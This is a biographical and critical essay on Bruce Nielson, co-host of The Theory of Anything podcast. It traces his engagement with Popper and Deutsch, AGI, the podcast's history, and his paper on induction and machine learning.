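# Bruce Nielson: software developer and co-host of The Theory of Anything

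## From software to Popper, Deutsch and the study of AI

Bruce Nielson is a software developer who writes and broadcasts about how knowledge grows and what that implies for artificial intelligence. He and Peter Johansen host the podcast *The Theory of Anything*, which they describe as a search for connections between nearly everything, with special emphasis on intelligence. He also writes a blog, The Four Strands. Both draw heavily on the work of Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, and David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing and has written two popular books that extend Popper's ideas. Nielson was already a programmer when he encountered their work, and he later went back to university because of an essay by Deutsch.

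### Guesses and refutations

Popper's theory of knowledge, called critical rationalism, holds that knowledge starts from a problem. Someone guesses at a solution, people look for errors in the guess, and whatever survives is used until a new problem requires another guess. Observation matters because it can expose errors, though it cannot prove a theory.

In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Vaden Masrani sets out the logic using the stock example of swans. Let G be the guess "all swans are white", and let e₁, e₂ and so on be reports of what people have seen, such as "all the swans observed in Austria in 1796 were white" and the same for 1797. If G is true, then each report must be true as well, which logicians write as G ⊢ eᵢ ("G entails eᵢ"). But no number of reports entails G, so (e₁ ∧ e₂ ∧ … ∧ e_N) ⊬ G. A single false report does refute G, because ¬eᵢ ⊢ ¬G. The useful test is therefore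 to look at swans somewhere new, and Europeans who did so in Australia found black ones, which refuted the guess. The next guess has to cover the black swans too, and it may also be refuted.

Induction is the supposed step from reports of observations to a general law. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that logic does not justify this step, and philosophers spent a long time trying to overcome his objection. As Masrani tells it, Popper answered that science doesn't need induction, because scientists can guess a law, deduce what follows from it, and check the results.

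Deutsch emphasizes explanation more than Popper did. He thinks a theory should explain why things are as they are, and that a good one is hard to vary, meaning that it stops working if you change a detail. The podcast's notes, collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of The Theory of Anything*, include "fairies did it" as an example of a bad explanation. It fails Deutsch's standard because fairies would account for any other outcome just as well.

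### Four theories and a program that explains

Deutsch's first book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), combines Popper's theory of knowledge with three other theories, and he calls them the four strands. A reader's summary at Econlib lists the other three as quantum mechanics (in the version with many parallel universes), the theory of computation and Darwinian evolution. Deutsch complains that specialists use each of these theories every day without accepting it as a description of reality. For instance, a physicist may calculate with quantum mechanics without believing in the other universes.

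According to *David Deutsch's Four Strands*, Deutsch chose these four strands because he ranks theories by how much they explain, where a physicist might rank them by range and accuracy. The post appeared on The Millennial Star, a Latter-day Saint group blog where some of Nielson's writing on Deutsch was first published. It is fairly safe to attribute the series to Nielson, though the evidence is indirect. Readers address its author as Bruce, and one post has a note about "Bruce's Rule of Summaries".

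The strands are supposed to support one another. Evolution produces variants and keeps those that work, and in Popper's account, scientists do something similar with guesses, so the post treats biological evolution as a special case of the growth of knowledge. Computation belongs among these theories of the world, though it looks like mathematics, because computers are physical objects and what they can compute depends on the laws of physics.

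The argument for thinking machines also rests on computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described computation using an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, while Alonzo Church devised a notation for it. Both could compute exactly the same things. Theorists then tried to design something more powerful, with several tapes or a two-dimensional sheet, but every design could compute only what Turing's machine could. The Church–Turing thesis is the unproven conjecture that nothing more powerful exists. The Millennial Star's *The Turing Principle* treats the thesis as Popper would, as a guess that has survived its tests so far.

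The Turing principle extends the thesis from calculations to nature, so that a suitable computer could simulate any physical process. Because a brain is a physical object, some program could do everything a brain does, including thinking. The notes to the podcast's eleventh episode call this a proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible.

"Proof" is too strong a word for the argument in the Millennial Star post, which is that science describes nature mathematically and all mathematics can run on a Turing machine. The second premise is wrong as stated. Turing showed that no general method can answer some well-defined questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. A law of nature could in principle be mathematical but not computable. The Turing principle is therefore a claim about physics, and it is well supported because no known law clearly violates it. Someone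 who denies that brains obey computable laws has made no logical mistake, but needs to explain what physics brains obey instead.

The principle also doesn't help a programmer write the program, because it implies only that the program exists, not what it looks like.

An ordinary computer is universal in the sense that it can run any program. Deutsch claims that people are universal in a similar way, as "universal explainers" who can come to understand anything that can be explained. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay addressed to readers of the forum LessWrong, uses the phrase "universal knowledge creators" for much the same idea and describes the method as guessing and criticism. Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean a program with this ability, while AI companies tend to use the term for a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Success at any number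 of tasks would not make a program an AGI in Deutsch's sense unless it could also create new explanations.

### A programmer reads Deutsch

Nielson's first degree was in computer science, but the theory didn't interest him. In The Millennial Star's *An Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, he recalls thinking that the course on Turing machines was a big waste of time: "I just wanted to program computers". He later wished he had paid attention. The public record contains little about the software career that followed, and gives no employer, job history or dates.

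Deutsch's books changed his mind about theory. The year he first read them is unknown, but one result was an interest in animal intelligence, which began after reading *The Fabric of Reality* and before *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch's second book, published in 2011, according to the notes to episode 37 of the podcast. Looking at animals as a programmer, Nielson found their intelligence beyond anything people know how to program, yet at times astonishingly stupid. This makes animals an awkward case for any theory that divides the world into minds that explain and machines that follow instructions.

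Reading Deutsch also led Nielson to two writers who disagree about machine minds. In The Millennial Star's *42*, he names Deutsch and these two as his three favourite non-fiction writers. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter argues that a thinking machine is possible and draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to suggest how one might work. The physicist Roger Penrose uses the same theorem to argue that no computer of the present kind will ever think. He expects some future physics to supply what is missing, a possibility that the Turing principle leaves open. Nielson preferred Deutsch of the three but was not wholly persuaded. In the post on the four strands, he wrote that Deutsch did not yet have enough observational evidence for the claim that the strands can answer the deepest human questions.

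By February 2011 Nielson was explaining Popper to others. His post of 3 February on Wheat and Tares (2011), another group blog, explains conjecture and refutation with quotations from Popper and from *The Fabric of Reality*. In the comments he calls himself a Popperian and admits that he has not read enough Popper yet. His reading of Popper is already a little unorthodox. He says that people see causes everywhere, most of them imaginary, and that this habit is inductive reasoning, which supplies the mostly bad guesses that refutation then weeds out. In a footnote he doubts that conjecture and refutation alone can explain the growth of knowledge.

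One of the commenters objected that Popper did not think it even probable that the sun will come up tomorrow. Nielson took Popper's side and asked where anyone would start calculating such a probability. He said people expect the sunrise because they can explain it by the turning of the Earth and have no rival theory that predicts otherwise. The commenter replied that any such explanation assumes the laws of nature will stay the same overnight. A critical rationalist can answer that this assumption is part of the guess and is kept or rejected with it, but that answer understandably leaves people unsatisfied. Nielson also conceded a little to the commenter by calling the belief "justified", a word Popper avoided because he thought no theory is ever justified.

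A week later, in Wheat and Tares' *Kuhn vs Popper* (2011), Nielson turned to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whose account many readers treat as the main rival to Popper's. Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time fitting observations to the accepted theory and put up with mismatches for years. If every mismatch counted as a refutation, he wrote, scientists would have to reject all theories at all times. Nielson largely agrees. He describes a friend, a physics professor, who was studying atomic constants whose measured values did not quite match the theory, and who hoped a more precise measurement would close the gap. Nielson concludes that a theory is only really refuted when a better one is available, so refutation is always a comparison between theories. On this view, most anomalies are like the professor's constants, and the black swan is an unusually clean case. Unlike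 Kuhn, Nielson thinks science gets closer to reality.

### "Creative Blocks" and the return to university

In 2012 Deutsch published "Creative Blocks", an essay on AGI, in the magazine *Aeon*. According to the notes to episode 58, recorded about a decade later, the essay inspired Nielson to go back to school for a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

Deutsch's essay begins by arguing that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, yet in his judgement the attempt to build it had made no progress in six decades. He attributes the failure to philosophy. To write an ordinary program, such as one that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, a programmer needs only a specification of which outputs should go with which inputs. Nobody can write such a specification for a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, because listing the acceptable outputs would require already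 having the explanation. Testing behaviour from the outside does not help either, so the programmer needs a theory of how minds create explanations, and no such theory exists.

Deutsch thought that most researchers were relying instead on induction, which he considered a false theory. As a counterexample, he pointed out that for decades every year he had seen began with "19", yet he was not at all surprised when years began to start with "20", because he understood how calendars work. A system that merely extended the pattern would have expected "19" again. A defender of machine learning can answer that a system with enough data would also learn the rule for counting, and the question is then whether finding such a rule is a kind of explaining. Deutsch concluded that the field needed a new idea about knowledge and that Popper's work was the place to start.

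Nielson could program and had been reading Popper, so it probably appealed to him when Deutsch, a physicist he admired, argued that the two subjects met at an unsolved problem that bigger computers and better brain scans would not solve. His response, a course in machine learning, was an odd choice. Machine learning fits patterns to examples and applies them to new cases, so if the obstacle is philosophical, the course teaches the approach Deutsch had dismissed.

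He took such a course anyway. According to a guest biography in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Critical Rationalism & Religion with Bruce Nielson and Peter Johansen*, he did a master's in machine learning at Georgia Tech to pursue the problem of AGI. The biography does not include a year. The notes to episode 28, from August 2021, recommend the episode to students on the university's online master's programme in computer science, which suggests that Nielson knew the courses but does not establish that he took the degree online.

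Nielson explained his motive nearer the time. On 18 September 2018, in *Interesting Article*, Nielson (2018) told Fallible Ideas, an online discussion group for readers of Popper and Deutsch, that he had "recently" got into AI because he realised it was "the ultimate example of Popper's theories". Deutsch's essay had appeared six years earlier, so it may have influenced him slowly. He hoped that Popper's theory might help people to build AI, and that trying to build it might force them to understand Popper better, especially on how a mind comes up with conjectures, where Popper had least to offer.

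An anonymous member replied that almost nobody was working on this, and that the next step lay in the theory of knowledge rather than in code. Nielson agreed, but with a reservation that partly explains the degree. He thought writing code might itself lead to the philosophical advance, because ideas "crystallize via coding" in a way they otherwise don't.

He also proposed collecting existing AI research that already matched Popper, and suggested starting with the textbook *Artificial Intelligence* by Patrick Winston of MIT. He liked it partly because Winston showed little interest in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which Nielson called "CLEARLY the wrong path to AGI". The anonymous member pointed out that the book was old, which might fully explain Winston's lack of interest. That seems right, and it makes the book weak evidence against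 deep learning. Nielson's claim was confident even for 2018, and every leading AI system since then has been built with deep learning. The claim could still be true of AGI in Deutsch's sense, but Nielson gave the group no argument for it.

The same member then listed what a critical rationalist would want from an AI. It would have to brainstorm ideas and criticise them. The criticisms would be ideas too, also open to criticism, so when two ideas contradicted each other the program would have to work out which was mistaken. Its ideas would also have to be able to change how it thinks, whereas existing programs keep their data separate from the procedures that work on it. In this member's view, even evolutionary algorithms fell short. They vary candidate solutions and select among them much as nature does, but a human designs the score that determines which candidates survive, and the program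 has little or no ability to question it.

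## The podcast and its co-hosts

Nielson started *The Theory of Anything* about a year and a half after that exchange. The first episode, "We Don't Need No Stinkin' Experts", came out on 29 February 2020, according to My Podcast Data, which reproduces the show's own notes. His two partners, Cameo and Carey, appear in the notes by first name only, and the notes include nothing about who they were or why the three of them decided to make a podcast.

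### A course for two beginners

The first four episodes are a course in Popper's theory of knowledge as Deutsch interprets it. Nielson taught it to Cameo and Carey, who heard the theory for the first time while recording and so had no chance to prepare objections. The notes leave open whether they would agree with it or "think it's a bunch of baloney". That openness suits a theory that relies heavily on criticism, though beginners are better at spotting unclear ideas than wrong ones.

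The notes to the first lesson include a joke about offending experts everywhere and driving away anyone with a political opinion on climate change. Popper's theory does challenge experts' authority, because it holds that nobody can prove a theory. What matters is how well a claim has stood up to criticism, whoever made it. This doesn't justify ignoring experts, who usually know the criticisms best.

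In the second lesson, on 21 April, Nielson argued that the scientific method taught in schools is wrong. Pupils typically learn that scientists collect observations, form a hypothesis and confirm it by experiment. Popper would object to the first and last of these steps, because scientists need a problem before they know what to observe, and no experiment can confirm a general law. The lesson then covered the difficulties that any better theory of knowledge must overcome. According to the notes, many people, especially postmodernists, think these difficulties are insurmountable and undermine all of science.

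In "The Popper-Deutsch Solution", on 30 April, Nielson addressed how knowledge can progress if nobody is ever certain. His answer was the cycle of guesses and refutations. A theory can be better than its rivals without being proved, so progress doesn't require certainty.

Many guesses survive any given test, and some of them are silly, so the fourth lesson, on 9 May, was about what makes an explanation good. One of the bad explanations in the notes is "because I said so". A parent could use it to support any instruction or its opposite, so it can be rejected by Deutsch's hard-to-vary standard without an experiment. The course ended with this standard, which is Deutsch's addition to Popper, and the differences between the two men's ideas later became one of the show's main subjects.

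The next few episodes were lighter. In June 2020 the hosts compared Deutsch's real work on time travel with an *Avengers* film in which a character mentions the "Deutsch Proposition", and a week later they interviewed Sarika Nayak, a dance teacher who had moved from India. The argument in an October episode on Disney's *Star Wars* films was that good art is hard to vary, which would explain why it is easy to spoil. Deutsch's standard for explanations fits films only loosely. A changed explanation fails because it no longer accounts for the facts, but a film has no facts to account for, so a critic still has to explain what a changed film fails to do.

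### Lessons in computing

In December 2020 Nielson returned to teaching with three weekly episodes on the theory of computation. After the basics, he covered problems that a computer can solve in principle but perhaps not in a useful amount of time. The most important of these are called NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve all the others too. Nobody has found such a method, which Nielson treated as evidence, but not proof, that many problems take too long to solve in practice.

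The third episode covered the Turing principle and the possibility of AGI. It led into a panel discussion that Nielson released in three parts in January 2021. The guests were Dennis Hackethal, Ella Hoeppner and Thatchaphol Saranurak, all computer scientists who thought Popper could help people discover how to build AGI. They distinguished AGI from existing AI, answered objections to it, and described their own theories and research. In 2018 the anonymous member of Fallible Ideas had told Nielson that almost nobody was working on this, but he had now found three people who were at least trying.

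The most technical lesson was episode 28, from August 2021, on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In the method it covers, Q-learning, the program keeps a table with an entry for every situation s and every action a. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow if the program takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each action the program receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects its estimate:

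Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in square brackets is the error, the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the best estimate for any action a′ in the new situation. The number α sets how much of the error to correct at once, and γ sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. With enough trials the estimates settle, and the program can choose the action with the highest estimate. This works for any "Markov decision problem", where what happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

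The video version included the mathematical theory and a proof, which Nielson cut from the audio. In episode 43, in April 2022, he replaced the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for situations it wasn't trained on. A game like Go has far too many positions for a table.

### Cameo, Tracy and Peter Johansen

Carey seems to have left after the opening course, since the notes to the next episodes mention only Nielson and Cameo. Cameo was Nielson's regular partner for the computing lessons and the AGI panel. After the proof that AGI is possible, Cameo asked him how religious people view such theories. In 2021 the two interviewed Bart Vanderhaegen, a consultant who uses Popper's ideas to help companies develop and correct their plans.

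Tracy first appeared in August 2021, talking about Marvel television shows with Nielson and Cameo. Her largest contribution came in June 2022, when she led an episode on narcissistic and borderline personality disorders. The hosts admitted that some disorders are so serious that there is currently little hope of helping people who have them. Tracy asked why that is, if everyone is a universal explainer.

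Nielson spent the next two episodes on an answer. According to the notes on Nielson and Johansen's page for the show, he listed seven ways in which genes could shape people's personalities and ideas without limiting what they can understand. For example, genes affect a person's looks, and a culture's standards of beauty then affect how happy that person is. Genes can also act through perception, attention, pleasure and pain. Nielson called the list testable, which matters because a theory that allows genes enough indirect routes could fit almost any finding. He conceded that he could not yet answer Tracy completely, and he ended with the strongest problem he knew of for his view, the extreme heritability of psychopathy in some children.

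Peter Johansen's name first appears in the notes to episode 54, dated 13 March 2023 in My Podcast Data's later listing, *Explore every episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything*. The notes contain no announcement that he was joining, so he may have started a little earlier. Cameo stayed on at first. All three discussed quantum immortality in May, and in July Cameo made a comic book about Deutsch with AI. Cameo's name does not appear in the notes after that.

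In July 2024, when episode 89 was the latest, the podcast's Apple Podcasts page still listed only Nielson. By episode 101, in January 2025, the page credited the show to "Bruce Nielson and Peter Johansen".

The only account of Johansen's background is on the Christian Transhumanist Association's page for *Critical Rationalism & Religion with Bruce Nielson and Peter Johansen*, an episode of another podcast with both men as guests. It describes him as a former atheist from a forum devoted to Sam Harris, a writer known for criticizing religion. Johansen founded the Facebook group the Many Worlds of David Deutsch, and after Deutsch he "isn't sure what he is anymore". The page doesn't mention his work or education.

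Johansen already knew Deutsch's ideas, so he could ask questions that Cameo and Carey could not have asked in 2020. In episode 54 he asked why Brett Hall, another broadcaster on Deutsch, thinks that universal explainers must all have equal intellectual capacity. Nielson replied with the strongest version of Hall's argument he could make. A month later Johansen and a guest, Lulie Tanett, questioned Nielson for three hours about religion, including how Latter-day Saint theology compares with the four strands. Nielson presents the material in most later episodes, though the notes focus on the presenter and may understate Johansen's part.

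### Longer studies and more guests

Nielson released 11 numbered episodes in 2020, 26 in 2021 and 14 in 2022. After a gap from October 2022 to mid-January 2023, he released 21 in 2023 and 28 in 2024. The episodes also grew longer. The opening course lasts about three hours and 25 minutes in total, while a single episode from July 2023, on whether evidence can ever support a theory, lasts three hours and ten minutes.

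In the early lessons Nielson explained other people's theories, but by early 2024 he was using the show to work out his own. He devoted six episodes to Deutsch's account of knowledge, then two in April to his interpretation of Popper's theory. The first of those two, on what Nielson calls Popper's ratchet, "may (or may not) be his magnum opus", according to the notes.

Nielson often discussed a book or paper on the show before a related interview. In June 2024 he discussed a book by the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who argues that aiming at a specific goal can hinder discovery and that people should pursue whatever seems interesting. Stanley came on the show in October, and Nielson looked for a counterexample to his thesis. Nielson spent another episode summarising a long paper about Popper and economics so that listeners without access to it could follow the next interview, with the criminologist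 Brian Boutwell.

Some guests disagreed with the hosts about fundamentals. Ivan Phillips is a Bayesian, so he thinks people should adjust the probability of a theory as evidence comes in, an approach Popper rejected. Nielson called his presentation by far the best explanation of Bayesianism he had seen, but it did not convert him. The philosopher Stephen Hicks compared critical rationalism with Ayn Rand's Objectivism. Hicks writes in *Critical Rationalism and Objectivism* that they discussed whether a philosopher needs a good account of perception and concepts before turning to experiments and theories. Popper's account starts from problems and guesses, which raises the question of where the concepts in a guess come from. Nielson devoted several episodes to concepts in the following years.

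The show held its first round table in June 2023, when six guests joined Nielson and Johansen to discuss Deutsch's "principle of optimism", the claim that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. Later round tables covered morality, genes, and whether *Brave New World* or *1984* is the better warning. Other episodes grew out of arguments on social media, where many of the online critical rationalists Nielson calls "CritRats" debate one another. Dan Gish, whom Nielson knew from Twitter, asked whether large language models refute the universal explainer hypothesis because nobody can understand how they work, and Nielson invited him on the show to hear an answer.

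### Deutsch on the show

Deutsch first appeared on the podcast partly by accident. On 9 and 10 January 2021, followers of Popper held a 24-hour online gathering, and the organisers asked Nielson to host a session on how Deutsch had brought a new generation to Popper's philosophy. At the last minute Nielson learned that Deutsch was attending, so he let people question Deutsch instead. The podcast released the recording on 11 January as an unnumbered special. Nielson also spoke to Deutsch privately about the definition of knowledge, and in May 2022 he reported on the conversation from his notes.

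The hosts finally interviewed Deutsch themselves for episode 100, released on 23 December 2024. It lasts almost two and a half hours, and according to the notes on Nielson and Johansen's page, Nielson "stumbles over himself fan-boying". He still asked difficult questions, including several about the Omega Point, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory that a universe collapsing in the right way would allow unlimited computation before it ended. Deutsch had used the theory in the last chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* and abandoned it in his next book. He thinks observation has refuted it and Tipler does not, so Nielson asked him about the disagreement.

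Nielson also asked whether it was rational to wear a mask during the COVID pandemic. This is a hard question for a critical rationalist, because Popper's method is to test theories severely, and people had to decide about masks before anyone had enough data to do that. A Bayesian can estimate the probabilities, however roughly, and act on them. Someone who rejects this approach needs another way to choose between theories that have barely been tested.

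Johansen's questions were more about people. He asked about free will, whether genes try to coerce us, and what Deutsch would conclude if studies showed that authoritative parenting was best for children. Deutsch has long opposed coercing children. That April, the hosts had discussed a 1992 interview in which he argued that parents should let children play video games as much as they want. The published notes list the questions without the answers. In episode 134, Nielson was still working through what Deutsch had told him about probability.

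### Since episode 100

The podcast covered religion more often in 2025. In episode 106 the hosts discussed a 1969 interview in which Popper defended agnosticism. Nielson called himself a fideist in the same episode, meaning someone who thinks that something like faith has a legitimate place in the search for truth. The hosts had already chosen a paper on William Bartley for the next episode, not realising that the subjects would overlap. Bartley was a philosopher who fell out with Popper after accusing him of fideism.

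Episode 139, "The Rational Doomers", was out by May 2026. The hosts had begun recording something else and went off on a tangent about people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. There may already be an episode 140, because My Podcast Data's later listing has 141 entries and the 2021 special accounts for only one of the two beyond 139.

The show's description has also changed. In January 2025 the stated aim was still to look at intelligence through "the Popper-Deutsch Theory of Knowledge", which joined the two names as the third lesson's title had. Nielson and Johansen now call it "Karl Popper's Theory of Knowledge", and they have added religion to the list of subjects the four strands might explain.

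## The Four Strands blog and the paper on machine learning

Nielson's blog, The Four Strands, was running by January 2021, when he linked to it in the notes to Deutsch's first appearance on the podcast. Some posts are companions to episodes, and others cover subjects such as determinism and animal suffering.

Masrani, a critical rationalist who works in machine learning, recommends both and especially likes Nielson's distinction between determinism and predictability. In a deterministic world the present fixes the future, but that doesn't mean anyone can work it out in advance. For example, computer programs follow their rules exactly, yet Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will halt. Masrani thinks even Popper, who rejected determinism, missed this distinction. Nielson considers determinism one of our best theories.

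### The problems of refutation

The blog also has a ten-post series on "the problems of refutation", which Nielson listed in the notes to two episodes in March 2022. According to My Podcast Data, he had collected these problems over the years and thought they counted against Popper. One was probably his point from 2011 that scientists put up with anomalies until they have a better theory. Another well-known problem of refutation, which he discussed in a later episode, is the Duhem–Quine problem, which is that no experiment tests a theory in isolation. When astronomers found Uranus off its predicted path, they could deduce only that at least one of their assumptions was wrong. They could have blamed Newton's laws, but they guessed instead that there was an unknown planet, and found Neptune.

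A chance encounter with the Popper scholar Danny Frederick prompted Nielson to return to Popper's own writings. He became convinced that Popper uses "refutation", "falsification" and even "theory" in unusual senses, and that critics and admirers both misread him as a result. He now thinks all the problems on his list are pseudo-problems.

The notes don't define Popper's special sense of "refutation" either, though in later notes Nielson and Johansen tease listeners who assume it means showing a theory to be false. Their view has support in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where Popper wrote that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because someone can always question the experiment. On this reading, scientists who refute a theory decide that it has failed a test and may have to change their minds, so the case of Neptune is not an objection to Popper.

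Several of the posts are about whether refutation and verification are really different. Observation can refute "all swans are white" but not verify it. It can verify "there is a black swan", since one bird is enough, but no search can refute that claim, because the swan may be somewhere else. Popper called bare existence claims like this non-empirical, because by "empirical" he meant "open to refutation by observation". The label sounds absurd if you are looking at the swan, and this may be the puzzle behind the eighth post, "But What If You Verify a Theory That Can Only Be Verified?"

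When two theories predict opposite results, an observation that counts against one seems to count in favour of the other. Nielson called his fifth post "There is Nothing Wrong with the Language of Support", although many critical rationalists avoid saying that evidence supports a theory. He returned to the subject in the episode *A Critical Rationalist Defense of Corroboration*, where he also questioned the Popperian "war on words".

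Frederick seems to have made Nielson a more careful reader of Popper, but I doubt that every problem on the list is just a matter of vocabulary.

When an experiment contradicts a prediction, a scientist has to decide which assumption to blame. Nielson's answer is Popper's ratchet, the rule that any repair to the theory must make it more testable.

### From Popper to Campbell

In 2018 Nielson called AI "the ultimate example of Popper's theories". In the summer of 2021 he tried to work out how, using the work of Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who extended Popper's account of science to knowledge of every kind. Campbell coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of that name. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, he was also the first to analyze the whole range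 of processes that produce knowledge, from genetic mutation to scientific models.

Campbell called the process blind variation and selective retention. Variants arise without foresight about which will work, and the successful ones stay. One of his examples is the paramecium, a single-celled creature. When blocked, it tries one direction after another until it finds an open one, then keeps going that way until it meets another obstacle. The directions are the variants, though none inherits anything from the one before.

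One of these processes can also run inside another. Biological evolution produced the immune system, which runs its own, faster search by mutating antibody genes and keeping the antibodies that match an invader.

Campbell predicted that every gain in knowledge would turn out to need variation and selection, and Popper strongly endorsed the theory. But Deutsch claimed in *The Beginning of Infinity* that no existing evolutionary algorithm had created knowledge. Nielson compared the two positions in episode 25, on 28 June 2021, and two weeks later he tested Campbell's prediction against machine learning. His main case was gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Gradient descent might create knowledge by variation and selection, create it by induction, or create none despite the obvious improvements.

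### Two kinds of induction

That October he published *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) with Daniel Elton, who had already written about applying Deutsch's idea of good explanations to AI. The paper starts from an apparent conflict. Textbooks present machine learning as induction from data, and machine learning works, but Popper called induction a refuted theory.

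They answer that "induction" has two meanings. Baconian induction, named after Francis Bacon, is the inference to a universal law that Hume criticised. It is meant to provide certainty or at least justification, and they say it doesn't exist. Statistical induction, which they accept does exist, uses a sample to estimate, for instance, how common white swans are. It yields useful rules of thumb but not certainty, justification or explanations.

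Even this weaker induction depends on a theory that the sample can't supply. A statistician in sixteenth-century Europe could have taken a good random sample and found that 100% of swans were white. A bigger European sample would have given the same answer. The statistician would have had to guess that location mattered.

Popper made much the same point with an imaginary machine, in a passage that Masrani quotes. Steel and brass balls of various colours roll past the machine, which counts them and looks for regularities. It may find that steel balls always come in threes, or that 40% of them are yellow. Popper accepted that such a machine learns from experience. But it succeeds because its builders matched it to a world with that kind of regularity, and no one can learn by induction whether the world is of the right kind.

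Nielson later found a similar argument in a machine-learning textbook by Tom Mitchell, who calls it the futility of bias-free learning. For example, if objects have three yes-or-no features, there are 2³ = 8 possible objects and 2⁸ = 256 rules for sorting them into two classes. If a program has seen the correct class for seven of the objects, two of the 256 rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. A program with no prior preference among rules has no basis for choosing between them, so every program that generalises must have some "bias", such as a preference for simple rules.

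In the notes to *The Critical Rationalist Case For Induction!?* (August 2024), Nielson describes Mitchell's argument and Popper's as the same argument in different words. That is mostly right, since Mitchell's bias plays the same role as Popper's guess, but a scientist can criticise and replace a guess, whereas a typical learning program has no way to evaluate its own bias. Nielson also wonders whether "anyone out there in the world other than me" wants to apply Popper to machine learning like this. At least one listener was interested in 2021, when the blog post *Knowledge Creation and Induction* responded to episode 26. The post rejects the label "inductive" altogether, on the grounds that Popper's scientists use observations too.

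Nielson and Elton also criticise Solomonoff induction, a much more exact theory. In it, an ideal learner considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter ones more weight, halving it for each extra bit of length. AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, is an imaginary agent that learns this way and chooses its actions accordingly. No computer can run either exactly.

Two further problems, which Nielson and Elton name without explaining, concern the starting probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

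P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

If the learner starts by giving the true hypothesis a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. And if the learner already knew evidence e before anyone thought of hypothesis h, then P(e) and P(e | h) are both 1, so e can't raise the probability of h. Yet astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, and physicists still counted the explanation as a success for his theory. Solomonoff's scheme includes every program, so it avoids the zero problem for any world a computer could simulate, but for the same reason nobody can run it.

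### Is gradient descent a search?

In place of induction, Nielson and Elton offer their version of Campbell's process:

1. Start with a problem.
2. Guess one or more solutions.
3. Measure how well they work.
4. Over time, keep the better ones.
5. Go back to step 2 until the solution is good enough or stops improving.

They drop Campbell's word "blind", so the variants can be random, exhaustive or guided by a rule of thumb. The phrase "over time" allows methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. The procedure therefore covers every search algorithm, including route finders and chess programs that examine possible moves.

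It also covers deep learning, which they interpret as two nested searches. In the outer search, someone tries a set of hyperparameters, such as the network's size or the size of each training step. In the inner search, the program measures the network's error, calculates how the error would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights in the direction that should reduce it. The program repeats this until the error stops falling, and then the outer search continues with new hyperparameters.

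Nielson and Elton then look for counterexamples to Campbell's claim that variation and selection are the only way to create knowledge. One candidate is naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies the probabilities of separate pieces of evidence. A better one is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A program can do this by gradient descent, but it can also use a direct formula, the normal equations. Nielson and Elton conclude that Campbell "may be incorrect."

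A small invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a program has to fit y = wx to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). The direct formula divides the sum of the products xy by the sum of the squares x²:

w = (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2²) = 10/5 = 2

Gradient descent starts from a guess, say w = 0. Half the squared error is ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²], and its slope is 5w − 10. With a step size of 0.1, the program repeatedly replaces w with w − 0.1(5w − 10), which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each step halves the remaining distance to 2.

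The direct formula produces only one candidate, so it does not seem to vary or select anything. If picking 2 from all the possible numbers counted as selection, solving any equation would count as evolution, and Campbell's prediction would exclude nothing.

Gradient descent is a less clear case of selection than Nielson and Elton suggest. With a step size of 0.5, the same program goes from 0 to 5, then to −2.5, then to 8.75, getting worse every time. It keeps each new value because the basic method has no step for rejecting a value that is worse than the last. Someone has to notice the failure and try a smaller step. In this example, selection happens in the outer search, while the inner search mostly follows a calculation.

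Campbell had a possible defence against the direct formula, since he thought that shortcuts could replace trial and error but contained knowledge that earlier trial and error had produced. Mathematicians had to discover the formula, and somebody had to guess that a straight line would suit the data. Nielson and Elton use a similar defence for Bayesian methods, which they say work only inside a larger process of trial and error. If that defence works for Bayesian methods, it should also work for linear regression, and then neither example refutes Campbell. But his theory then becomes much harder to test, since almost any method has some trial and error in its history.

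Nielson and Elton suggest that the advantage of variation and selection may be practical, because the normal equations require too much computation for large problems. That is plausible, and no such formula exists for deep networks. Their other comparison is weaker. They report error rates of nearly 20% for naive Bayes and 0.21% for a deep network on a standard test of handwritten digits. But naive Bayes assumes that the pixels are independent of each other once the digit is given, which is a poor assumption about handwriting and could explain the gap by itself.

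### Masrani's objections

Masrani and Nielson agreed to a friendly "adversarial collaboration", in which each would criticise the other's arguments on his own blog. Masrani's main complaint about the philosophy is that Nielson and Elton confuse reasoning with logical entailment. They write that reasoning from specific statements to a universal one is always invalid. Masrani replies that the problem of induction shows only that specific statements don't entail a universal one. "Susan will be late today, because she has been late before" is a reasonable argument, though its premise doesn't guarantee its conclusion. Popper's method never needed such a guarantee, so Masrani sees no conflict between Popper and machine learning to resolve.

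He is right about the wording, but his version of the problem is too narrow. Hume also argued that reasoning from past experience to a probable conclusion already assumes the future will resemble the past. Someone who relies on Susan's record without claiming a proof still needs an answer to that argument.

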